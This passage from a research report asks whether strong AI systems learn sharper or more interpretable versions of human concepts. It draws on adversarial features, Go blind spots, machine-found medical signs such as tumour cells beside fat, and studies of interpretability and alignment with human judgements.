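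To show that such features exist, they took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, and chose a wrong class for each, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier classified the image as the wrong class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the results look like normal photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

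With wrong classes chosen at random, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, each class was always given the same wrong label, so that all dogs might be labelled "cat". A network that learned to recognise dogs by their visible shape would then call every normal dog a cat. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned some pattern in the tiny changes that is also present in normal photographs of cats.

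This is good evidence for machine-only concepts, because the patterns predict the label and people can't see them. But the classifiers are not superhuman overall, so the experiment doesn't show how much superhuman systems depend on such concepts. Some of the patterns might also look familiar if researchers could magnify them. For example, a faint fur texture would be a human concept at a contrast too low for people to see.

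In one of several published replies, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the tiny changes also contained faint traces of ordinary visible features. He found that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. This weakens that result, but it's a less convincing explanation of the second version, where much stronger visible features point to the wrong answer.

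Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network trained on unaltered images that are all mislabelled can still learn to classify images correctly. He regards the original experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. The new network may therefore have picked up some of what the first network had learned, and its accuracy doesn't measure the invisible patterns alone.

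In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these exist and claim only that useful non-robust features are another cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls blind spots in one particular set of weights "adversarial bugs". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that real features should be enough to learn good general representations of images, and disputes that non-robust features meet this higher standard. Even if they don't, a pattern that helps with only one task is still a concept in the sense used here.

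Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to separately trained networks learning similar non-robust features. Go programs also share the mistake about rings. Networks can therefore converge on the same feature even when it doesn't match a human concept.

The invisible patterns are also a problem for the claim that the concepts of superhuman systems are easier to interpret. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on these patterns, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Training a classifier to resist small changes to its input makes it rely more on visible features. But its concepts then look human partly because its developers steered it away from the invisible patterns, so the resemblance is little evidence that good classifiers converge on human concepts by themselves.

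### Sharper on average or in every clear case

Defenders of the refinement claim can reply that a concept may be sharper on ordinary cases and worse on rare ones. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 groups from normal Go games are large rings. The network misclassifies all the rings and 1% of the other groups, while strong players misclassify none of the rings and 5% of the others. The network makes 1,099 mistakes and the players make 4,995, so the network's concept of a living group is much sharper on average.

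People also make systematic mistakes. Arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines can make them look unequal in length, but nobody concludes that people lack the concept of length. A 2023 study by Veerabadran and colleagues, cited by Tseng and colleagues, reported that subtle adversarial changes to images can influence people too. Grandmasters may also have undiscovered weaknesses, since nobody has been able to train an attacker on millions of games against a frozen copy of one.

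This defence is reasonable, but people can correct for illusions more reliably than KataGo has corrected for its mistake. A person who doubts their eyes can measure the lines, and a Go player who loses a ring of stones once can learn to watch for the next one. The nearest equivalents for KataGo are more search and more training, and neither has reliably removed the mistake.

Accepting the defence means giving up part of the refinement claim. *Average-case sharpness* means the machine's concept makes fewer mistakes than the human one over a stated range of cases, such as positions from normal games. *Worst-case sharpness* means it is also right in every case that is clear to competent people. KataGo's concept of a living group may well be sharper on average, but not in the worst case. Anyone making the refinement claim should therefore state the range of cases it covers and exclude cases that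 an opponent can choose.

The restriction also affects how researchers should test for refined concepts. In the example with 100,000 groups, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no large ring about 37% of the time. The network's judgement could then match the players' on every clear case, predict better on the others, and pass the test for refinement. Someone who probed KataGo for liberty counts in normal games could similarly be wrong to conclude that the network has exactly the human concept. The drop in probe accuracy on Chess960 shows why it is useful to test unfamiliar positions, but random ones may not be enough. An adversary found the problem with large rings by searching for positions where KataGo fails, and tests for refined concepts should include such a search.

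## Medical images: machine-found signs that doctors try to learn

In Go, players can find out whether a group of stones was alive by playing on, regardless of what KataGo's network computed. Medicine also has outcomes that don't depend on anyone's prediction, such as how long a patient survives. Doctors have long used named signs to predict these outcomes, and for many signs they know how often two doctors agree. Researchers can therefore ask whether a machine's concept matches a known sign, whether it predicts better, and whether a doctor can learn it.

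### Tumour cells beside fat

After colon cancer surgery, doctors decide on further treatment partly by stage, which depends on how deep the tumour has grown and whether it has reached the lymph nodes. Patients at the same stage can have very different outcomes. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a system to predict deaths from the disease using slides of the removed tumour. They developed it on 3,652 stage II and III cases from Graz, Austria, then tested it on 1,239 other cases from the same period and 738 later ones.

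One network finds the tumour on the slides. A second takes small patches from that region, turns each into a list of numbers, averages the lists and calculates a risk score f. Nobody tells it which signs to look for. Training maximises the product, over all deaths from the cancer, of

e^f(Xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^f(Xⱼ)

Here Xᵢ is the set of slides from the patient who died, and the sum covers that patient and everyone else still under observation at the time of death. Suppose three patients remain, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. If the first dies, the fraction is 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. If the third dies, it is 0.09, so training raises that patient's score and lowers the others'.

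Wulczyn and colleagues measured performance by AUC, which here is roughly the chance that a patient who died of the cancer within five years had a higher score than one who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the system reached 0.70 and 0.69 on the two test sets. Nine items from the patients' records, including age and the components of stage, gave about 0.68 on both. Adding the system's score raised this to 0.73 and 0.72. The system therefore found something the records lacked, but this doesn't show that it was superhuman, because it was compared with recorded signs and not with pathologists' own forecasts.

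The nine items explained only 18% of the variation in the system's scores. To find out what explained the rest, the researchers sorted patches into 200 clusters, using a separate network that measures how similar two images look. Together, the amounts of these clusters in a patient's slides explained 73% of the variation in one test set and 80% in the other. Ten of the clusters alone explained about 60%.

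Three pathologists described these ten clusters, mostly in familiar terms such as tumour grade, gland shape and the scar-like tissue around the tumour. One cluster consisted of out-of-focus regions, so a score can also depend on how the slide was prepared or scanned.

The cluster most strongly linked to high risk scores showed small clumps of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, which the researchers called the tumour adipose feature, or TAF. Its patches had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next cluster. Among the signs pathologists already knew, tumour cells inside small vessels had the highest average, 1.03. The amount of TAF alone predicted five-year outcomes with an AUC of 0.66 in one test set and 0.68 in the other, nearly as well as the whole system.

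TAF comes from the image-similarity network, so it describes what tends to appear in high-risk patches and may not be a variable inside the survival network. A more direct test would be to edit the fat out of some images and check whether the risk score falls.

### Whether pathologists can use the sign

Wulczyn and colleagues first tested whether people could recognise TAF in 200 patches, half of which showed it. Two pathologists were right on 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches. Three people without that specialist training did slightly better on average, at 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%.

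Recognising TAF in a small patch is easier than judging a whole case. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested whole-case judgement on 258 consecutive patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied example patches, practised together on archived cases, then scored every case separately with an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes. For each case, they recorded whether TAF was absent, in one place, in several places or widespread.

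They chose the same one of the four categories in 72% of cases. On the simpler question of whether TAF was widespread, they agreed in 90%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For example, if both pathologists call a fifth of cases widespread, they will agree 68% of the time by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69. The study reports the same value.

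After resolving their disagreements, the pathologists classified 63 cases as widespread. Of these patients, 16 died of their cancer, compared with 20 of the other 195. The table gives stage-adjusted hazard ratios, which compare death rates between groups.

| Comparison | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| TAF widespread or in several places, against the rest | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
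| TAF widespread, against absent | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The first row was the main planned analysis, and its result for deaths from the cancer is not statistically significant. TAF in one place or several had no clear effect on survival, so only widespread TAF is a useful sign. The size of widespread TAF's effect is very uncertain because there were only 36 deaths from the cancer.

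This is still better evidence of learning than the grandmaster study, because the pathologists' scores predicted patient outcomes, while the grandmasters' scores measured agreement with AlphaZero. But only two pathologists took part, both from the same hospital, and several of the researchers had also worked on the original study.

### Refined, recombined or already known to people

Wulczyn and colleagues found that TAF predicted survival even among T3 tumours, which have all grown to a similar depth. This suggests that TAF is more than a proxy for depth, even though deeper tumours are more likely to reach fat. In the Monza study, stage remained a useful predictor after adjustment for TAF. If TAF were a refined version of stage, stage would have added little, so TAF is better described as a separate sign that complements stage.

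TAF could instead be a refined version of a less formal sign. Pathologists already distinguish tumours that push against the surrounding tissue from those that infiltrate it in small clumps, and Wulczyn and colleagues note that TAF resembles infiltration. Neither study tested how much TAF adds to that distinction, or to tumour budding, in which single cells or tiny groups break away from the tumour's edge.

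A closer match came from pathologists in Augsburg, who had independently noticed that patients with colon cancer do worse when tumour cells touch fat cells. They called this sign SARIFA. The contact must be at the tumour's leading edge, with no inflamed or scar-like tissue in between, whereas TAF requires only that tumour cells be near fat.

Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared the two signs in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. They found SARIFA in 117 of the 175 original TAF patches they examined, including all 25 of the most typical ones, and in none of 125 patches without TAF. Some of the remaining TAF patches had a strip of other tissue between tumour and fat. In others, the supposed tumour cells next to the fat were inflammatory cells or clusters of nerve cells.

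They then examined 138 colorectal cancers without SARIFA, 45 of which had TAF. The patients with TAF did not have significantly worse survival than the other 93, which suggests that direct contact matters rather than mere closeness. But the patients with TAF did tend slightly toward shorter survival, and a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

If the result holds, SARIFA, the human sign, is a refined version of TAF, the machine-found one. The two agree on the clearest cases, and TAF adds little once someone knows whether SARIFA is present. Researchers would still need to show that SARIFA predicts survival better than TAF in the same patients. Pathologists also agree with one another about SARIFA at least as well as they do about TAF, with a kappa of 0.87 for colon cancer.

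But Reitsam and colleagues compared SARIFA with a cluster of similar-looking images, and the survival network could be making a finer distinction than the cluster shows. Researchers could check by comparing the network's risk scores for the 117 patches with direct contact and the 58 without. If the scores are much higher for patches with direct contact, the network already has something close to the pathologists' concept, and the clustering obscured it.

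In either case, people and machines came to focus on the same part of the tumour. *Recent advances of pathomics in colorectal cancer diagnosis and prognosis* describes an earlier program that also linked fat on slides to poor survival, so TAF was not entirely unexpected. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* used machine-found features to predict whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. One of these features resembled TAF, and Reitsam and colleagues found SARIFA in 11 of its 35 published examples. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* examined more than 4,000 patients from four groups and found direct contact with fat more often in tumours that deep learning rated as high-risk. Two familiar signs, budding and poorly developed tumour cells, were also more common in those tumours.

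These findings support convergence on human concepts, at least for what pathologists can see under a microscope. In this report's terms, TAF looks most like a recombined concept, since it joins abnormal tumour cells and fat, both of which pathologists already recognise. The evidence that it should guide treatment is weaker. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a meta-analysis, notes that every available study of direct contact looked back at existing cases. As of 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no sign on tissue slides that deep learning had found first and pathologists had adopted in routine practice.

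### Sex in photographs of the retina

Unlike pathologists, who already had words for tumour cells and fat, eye doctors had no signs for telling a man's retina from a woman's. They thought the difference was invisible in fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye. A network that Poplin and colleagues reported in 2018, trained on about 1.8 million of these photographs, was clearly superhuman at predicting a patient's sex. Its AUC was 0.97, which means that, given one male and one female eye, it would tell which was which about 97 times in 100.

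Poplin's team used attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a prediction. When the network predicted sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of the examples and the blood vessels in 71%. The maps suggest which parts of the image the network uses, but not which features of those parts. For example, it could be using the vessels' width, colour, position or number of branches.

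Networks trained on different data predicted sex less accurately. Korot, Pontikos, Liu and their co-authors reported 85.4% accuracy in healthy eyes from a second source, but only 69.4% when disease affected the fovea, the spot that provides the sharpest vision. Some of the information about sex is therefore probably near the fovea, although disease could also change other parts of the image. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (2021), Munk, Kurmann and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.80 on photographs from a varied group of patients.

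In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to turn such clues into signs that people could learn. They trained a network on 3,306 photographs and studied heat maps of its predictions. They also altered photographs to make the network more confident that an eye was male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a more prominent optic disc.

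They treated these pictures as a source of hypotheses and wrote down 14 differences that they could measure, such as the length of the vessels and the brightness of the area around the optic disc. In 100 new photographs, nine of the differences were statistically significant. In 400 more, five of the nine were significant again:

- male eyes had a greater total length of vessels;
- their vessels had more branches;
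- their vessels had more nodes, the points where branches meet or end;
- vessels covered more of the upper outer part of the retina;
- the area around the optic disc was darker.

The second set of photographs reduced the estimated difference between men and women in the number of nodes from 0.98 standard deviations to 0.30. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.30 would let someone pick the male eye from a male-female pair about 58% of the time, compared with 76% for a difference of 0.98.

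### Teaching the retinal signs

Delavari and colleagues then taught the signs to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In about 15 minutes of training, participants saw a presentation of the signs and then 50 practice pairs with the correct answers. Before and after training, each person judged 100 pairs without being told the answers.

| Group | Correct before training | Correct after training |
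|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at about chance and improved by the same amount. Delavari and colleagues compare this to sexing day-old chicks. That normally takes long experience, but beginners can learn it quickly once somebody explains the right feature, so the hard part of both tasks may be finding the rule.

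The improvement is convincing, but the five signs may not account for all of it. If the signs were independent and a person could measure each one perfectly, combining them would give about 65% correct. But three of the five are closely related measurements of the same vessels, so a perfect observer would probably do worse. People who judged the signs by eye still reached 66%. They may have learned other differences from the practice pairs, or the test pairs may have been easier than average. Testing a group that saw the practice pairs and answers without any explanation would help separate these possibilities.

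Delavari and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.73 on one test set and 0.66 on the other, so the trained participants nearly matched it. But networks trained on much larger sets have reached an AUC of about 0.97. Most of what those networks use to tell male from female retinas therefore remains unexplained. The list of signs also omits the fovea, because the researchers saw no consistent difference there in their pictures.

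*Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that predicted sex from known measurements, including colour, the shape of the optic disc and the paths of the vessels, with an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. This supports the idea that the networks partly recombine familiar properties of the eye. The networks' higher AUC of 0.97 could come from measuring the same properties better, combining them better or using something nobody has described. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a later study from Japan, still calls the features responsible "elusive".

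### Race in X-rays

Radiologists know of no sign of a patient's race in an X-ray. *Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of a study that Gichoya and colleagues published in 2022, reports that standard neural networks can nevertheless predict patients' self-reported race. Their accuracy was high on several kinds of medical image and on data from other sources.

The researchers checked whether differences between groups of patients, such as build or disease, explained the predictions. They also cropped the images, added noise and degraded them in other ways. The networks could still predict race from images in which clinical experts could not, so a single visible mark in one place is an unlikely explanation. The information seems to be spread across the image or present in several forms, so a heat map would be of little help.

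Like the non-robust features of image classifiers, the cue predicts a label, but people can't see it. It may have no single biological cause. Race is a social category, and patients who report different races may also differ in where they receive care and how staff take their X-rays. A network could predict race by combining many faint traces of these differences. Testing on data from other hospitals makes it less likely that the cue comes from a quirk of one hospital's equipment, but it could still come from practices that many hospitals share.

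*Reading Race* presents the finding mainly as a risk. If a model used race to misdiagnose Black patients, a radiologist looking at the same images could not tell.

### Altered images and sparse dictionaries

A heat map shows only where to look in an image, so researchers have developed ways to show what would have to change to alter a classifier's prediction. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), by Lang and colleagues, uses an image generator called StylEx, which learns separate visual attributes that influence a classifier and produces versions of an image with one attribute made stronger or weaker. A panel of medical, technical and social experts then discusses what each attribute might mean. The researchers applied the method to photographs of the outside of the eye, retinal photographs and chest X-rays, for predictions that included race, sex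 and high blood pressure. They report that it exposed associations that technical or clinical experts would probably have missed on their own.

The method comes closer to testing causes than a heat map does, because changing the attribute changes the classifier's output. But the panel still has to interpret the picture. If a generated eye looks both redder and slightly blurred, the classifier may be responding to only one of these changes. A generator is also unlikely to help with a cue that is too faint to see even when exaggerated.

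In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues used sparse dictionaries to replace the activations of medical image models with sparse features. Ten features were enough to retain up to 87.8% of the performance on later tasks, and a language model wrote descriptions of them. This is encouraging for the claim that the concepts of superhuman systems are easier to interpret, since a doctor could review ten features. But a fluent description doesn't show that a doctor could use it to recognise the feature in a new patient.

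*From Black Box to Biomarker* (2025) applies a dictionary to a network that detects Parkinson's disease from speech. The features correlate with measurements that speech researchers had already designed. The network relies mainly on how quickly the mix of frequencies changes and how noise-like the sound is during the quiet parts of the recording, where a listener might pay little attention. Background noise is also most audible in those parts, so it would be important to check whether patients and healthy speakers were recorded in similar conditions.

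A dictionary with thousands of features will match some known biological quantity by luck. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) tries to reduce this problem when comparing tissue-image models. It trains a dictionary on each model and tests whether the resulting features correspond to particular cell types. Because a model with more features has more chances to match, the benchmark first sorts every model's features into the same number of groups. Gene data can provide a check that doesn't depend on how tissue looks to a pathologist. If a feature seems to predict disease, researchers would still need to have doctors score it in patients from another hospital, without knowing the outcomes, as L'Imperio and colleagues did for TAF.

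### How easy these signs are

The three main cases differ greatly on the four meanings of "easy to interpret".

| | Tumour cells beside fat | Sex in the retina | Race in X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to locate | Found through a separate network | Yes, as the network's output | Yes, as the network's output |
| Easy to state | Yes | Only in part | No |
| Easy to predict | Yes, for 87–95.5% of patches | For about two pairs in three, after training | No |
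| Easy to learn and apply | Yes, when widespread | A little | No |

Researchers trained the networks to output sex and race, so they know exactly where to find these labels. This has almost no value, because they still don't know which properties of the image produce the labels.

Testing whether machine concepts are easier to interpret requires comparing them with human ones, and TAF allows a rough comparison. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 for spotting tumour cells inside small vessels on ordinary slides, a sign that pathologists routinely report. For tumour budding, the range is 0.41 to 0.93. By this measure, the two pathologists in Monza, who had just learned TAF, agreed about it much better than others had agreed about tumour cells in vessels. But the figures come from different pathologists and slides, and the Monza pair had practised together. SARIFA, which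 people found without a machine, has a higher kappa than TAF. As in chess, a fair test would be to teach the same experts unfamiliar concepts, some found by people and some by machines.

Published cases also make machine concepts look easier to understand than they are, because researchers can announce a new sign only if they can describe it. TAF was one of 200 clusters and stood out partly because it looked distinctive. All 200 together still left at least a fifth of the variation in the survival system's scores unexplained, and nobody can write a paper teaching pathologists to recognise that part. The race result became well known without an explanation because it revealed a danger. A similar cue for a disease would more likely be reported only as a high accuracy figure for a new model.

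Researchers could measure this bias by choosing 50 features at random from a medical network before looking at any of them. They would try to teach all 50 to doctors and report how many of the 50 the doctors learned, keeping the features that nobody could describe in the total.

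## Whether stronger models are easier to interpret

Researchers have tested randomly chosen parts of networks that classify ordinary photographs, comparing how often people could tell what a part responds to in stronger and weaker networks. The results are relevant to Olah's curve, in which concepts become clearer as models improve until the models reach about human level.

### Guessing what activates a unit

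*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine image classifiers. The smallest and oldest, GoogLeNet, has 6.8 million parameters, and the largest has 89 million. Some trained on about a million photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, and others on 400 million images from the web.

There were two reasons to expect larger models to be easier to interpret. Models trained on more data make more human-like decisions, perhaps because they use more human-like features. A larger model also has more units (single neurons, or groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across the image), so it has less need to use one unit for several things.

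The researchers randomly chose about 84 units from each model. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then guessed which of two new images activated it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

People were right about 80% of the time for every model, the same score as someone who knew the answer in 60% of the trials and guessed in the rest. Neither larger models nor more training data helped, and people scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet.

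The new images in this test were the most extreme ones available. When the researchers repeated the test for two of the models with images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, which are still strong examples, the scores dropped steeply. People had learned little beyond what a unit's clearest cases look like, so even a score of 80% is little evidence that they could follow a refined concept on unclear cases.

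GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network that Olah found easier to interpret than AlexNet. The comparison therefore starts with the later of the two networks in his example of rising interpretability. It is evidence that interpretability didn't keep rising in later networks, but not that it never rose.

### Scoring 835 models without people

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet alone with human participants would cost around $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new image q and a set of example images E. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

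p = σ(α·([s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)] − [s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)]))

The plus signs mark images that activate the unit strongly, and the minus signs mark those that activate it weakly. σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5, and α adjusts the scale to match human scores. Suppose the strong new image has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.40 to the weak ones, while the weak new image has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The number in the outer brackets is then 0.20 − (−0.10) = 0.30, and with α = 10 the program would be right with probability 0.95. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of new images.

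These scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores for whole models. For single units, the correlation was 0.80, about as high as the noise in the human data allows.

The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. More accurate classifiers tended to be less interpretable, with a correlation of about −0.5, so accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation between models. Most of the difference comes from the worst units. The best units score about 0.95 in nearly every model, but the less interpretable models have more units close to chance. A strong network could therefore have some refined concepts that are easy to interpret, along with many units that aren't.

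The team also followed one network through 100 passes over its training images. Its interpretability score jumped to about 0.93 during the first pass, then declined while its accuracy kept improving. They suspect that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. The score rises and falls as in Olah's curve, but it peaks while the network is still a poor classifier. A detector for blue is easy to interpret because it is simple, and it need not be sharper than the human concept of blue.

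Other measures can rank models differently. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores models on properties such as how clearly a unit's examples share a theme. It finds that smaller, less accurate convolutional networks are usually harder to interpret than larger, more accurate ones.

### Features instead of units

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the guessing task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60.0% for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, because they could still rule out an image that resembled the weak examples.

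In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Measured against the new baselines, however, ViT-B/32 leads, at about 27 points above baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50, so small differences between models in the original study are unreliable. The automated score also uses the weak examples and was checked against human results from the same task, so part of its link with accuracy could come from those examples.

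Colin and colleagues designed a new test that avoids the problem and uses features from sparse autoencoders instead of units. Participants saw photographs that activate a feature, with heat maps showing where it responds, and clicked where they expected it to respond in a new photograph. A score of 50 means the click was no better than an average point in the image. Other participants described features in their own words, and a language model measured how closely the descriptions agreed. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

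| Model | Trained on | Pointing score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Images with category labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Images with category labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and then adapt to many tasks. They classify ImageNet photographs more accurately than the first two, but their features were harder to interpret than those of ViT-B, which is about the same size.

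Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to capability, but they tested only six models, too few to establish this. With six models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.8 in either direction to be statistically significant. All the correlations they report for classification and for dividing an image into its parts are negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. These results show no sign that interpretability rises with capability, but they can't rule out that it falls substantially.

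The comparison between ViT-S and ViT-B comes closest to testing size alone, and the larger model did better at both tasks in the table. But its dictionary also had twice as many features. Dictionary size could matter for the foundation models too. If a network makes 50,000 useful distinctions and its dictionary has only 7,680 features, the dictionary has to merge or omit some distinctions, and merged features would look blurred even if the network's own concepts are sharp. Training larger dictionaries until the scores stop improving would show how much of the gap comes from dictionary size.

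Colin and colleagues suggest that the foundation models may have "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people, though there are more ordinary explanations. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from human-chosen category names, and the researchers selected the features that matter most for recognising those categories. The foundation models' features also tend to respond to large areas of an image, so an observer has less to point at. Models with more concentrated features had higher pointing scores (a correlation of 0.91), and DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2.

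Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but those descriptions agreed least with one another. Asking people whether a feature makes sense is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they understand it.

### Looking at the same parts of an image

A network's concepts could become more human-like without becoming easier to interpret, so other researchers have measured similarity to humans directly. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) used data from a game in which players mark the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object. For each of 84 networks, they mapped which pixels most affect the network's decision and compared these maps with the players' maps. They reported the similarity as a percentage of the similarity between two groups of players.

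DenseNet121 matched people best, at only 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match got worse. The most accurate, ConvNext, labelled 85.8% of the photographs correctly but matched people at only 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Even DenseNet121's result is modest, since a single average map, used for every photograph, matched people better than half of the networks did.

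Maps of influential pixels can mislead, as Kim's example of the scrambled network showed, so Fel and colleagues also tested recognition directly. They showed 199 people pictures of animals and other objects with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels revealed, and gave them about half a second to decide whether each picture showed an animal. More accurate networks again resembled people less.

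*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports the same pattern for the brain. It compares networks with recordings of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a region that responds to objects. Researchers fit a weighted sum of a network's activations to the neurons' responses to some images, then test how well it predicts their responses to others. The best predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where they explained about half of the variation in responses. Beyond that, more accurate networks predicted the responses less well. EVA-02, which labels ImageNet photographs better than people do, did no better than a small network from 2019.

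Linsley and colleagues think the strongest networks rely on things people mostly ignore, such as background textures and even watermarks. If so, the falling match with people doesn't mean that these networks have better concepts. A watermark may help predict the label in one collection of photographs but be useless anywhere else.

Training can change this trend. Fel and colleagues added a penalty for differences between a network's map and the players' map, and the four networks they trained this way became more accurate and more like people. Linsley and colleagues found that this training also improves the match with monkey neurons. In their comparison of maps, the network closest to people had learned to resist small adversarial changes to its input, which pushes a classifier toward visible features. A network can therefore be both accurate and humanlike, but the usual ways of increasing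 accuracy don't produce both.

### Choosing the odd one out

A person and a network can rely on the same part of an image and still group objects differently. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared networks' groupings with people's, using 1.46 million answers from people who picked the odd one out of three pictures. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. Even a perfect model of the typical person could therefore match only about 67% of the answers, while guessing would match a third.

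Given three pictures, a network's odd one out is the picture left over when the two with the most similar activations are paired. How often a network's choices matched people's was barely correlated with its accuracy on ImageNet (0.099). Making a network larger or changing its design also had little effect. The training data and task mattered much more, and networks that learned from captions or from more varied images agreed with people more often.

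Muttenthaler and colleagues also improved the match without retraining a network. They used people's answers about one set of pictures to learn a linear transformation of the network's activations, which stretches some directions and shrinks others. This also improved the match for other pictures and for two other sets of human judgements. The networks evidently already made many of the distinctions people use but gave them different weights, which resembles recombination more than refinement. The match was good for concepts related to food and animals and poor for those related to sport or royalty.

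However, *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reports that the simplest way of changing the weights to suit people made the activations less useful for other tasks. It therefore introduces a second method designed to avoid this.

These judgements may also help predict which networks people can interpret. Across their six models, Colin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the pointing score and agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Agreement about fine details didn't predict the score, and neither did attending to the same parts of an image as people do. Six models is again a very small sample, but if the result holds, people find a feature easier to interpret when it fits the broad categories they already use, and a concept that is sharper only in its details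 would be no easier to interpret.

### Agreement among the models themselves

Stronger models may be becoming more alike, whether or not they are becoming more like people. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks with different designs, data and tasks increasingly represent things in the same way, and proposes that they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. If human concepts reflect the same reality, this would be a reason to expect superhuman systems to have sharper versions of them.

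Huh and colleagues compare which items have similar activations in each model. In a set of 1,000 captioned photographs, for example, each photograph has ten others whose activations in a vision model are most similar to its own, and its caption has ten such neighbors in a language model. If the two groups share two items, the overlap is 0.2. Unrelated models would average about 0.01 across all the items. Huh and colleagues find that as vision and language models get larger, the distances between items in the two kinds of model become more alike.

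Critics have since disputed both the measurement and its interpretation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts that models learn surprisingly similar representations but notes that similarity is linked to performance only under this neighbour-overlap measure. Stronger models may therefore agree about which items are neighbours but not about how the items are otherwise arranged. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, challenges the evidence more directly. According to the summary in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), they argue that part of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, because more of these are possible between larger models.

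*The Concept of Representation in ML* adds an older problem from philosophy. Suppose a feature in each of two models responds to dogs and, on a dark night, to foxes. The features could represent dogs and respond to foxes by mistake, or they could represent "dog, or fox in the dark" and make no mistakes. We can't determine which from their agreement or from more correlations of the same kind, so the paper recommends studying how the models use their representations in a task.

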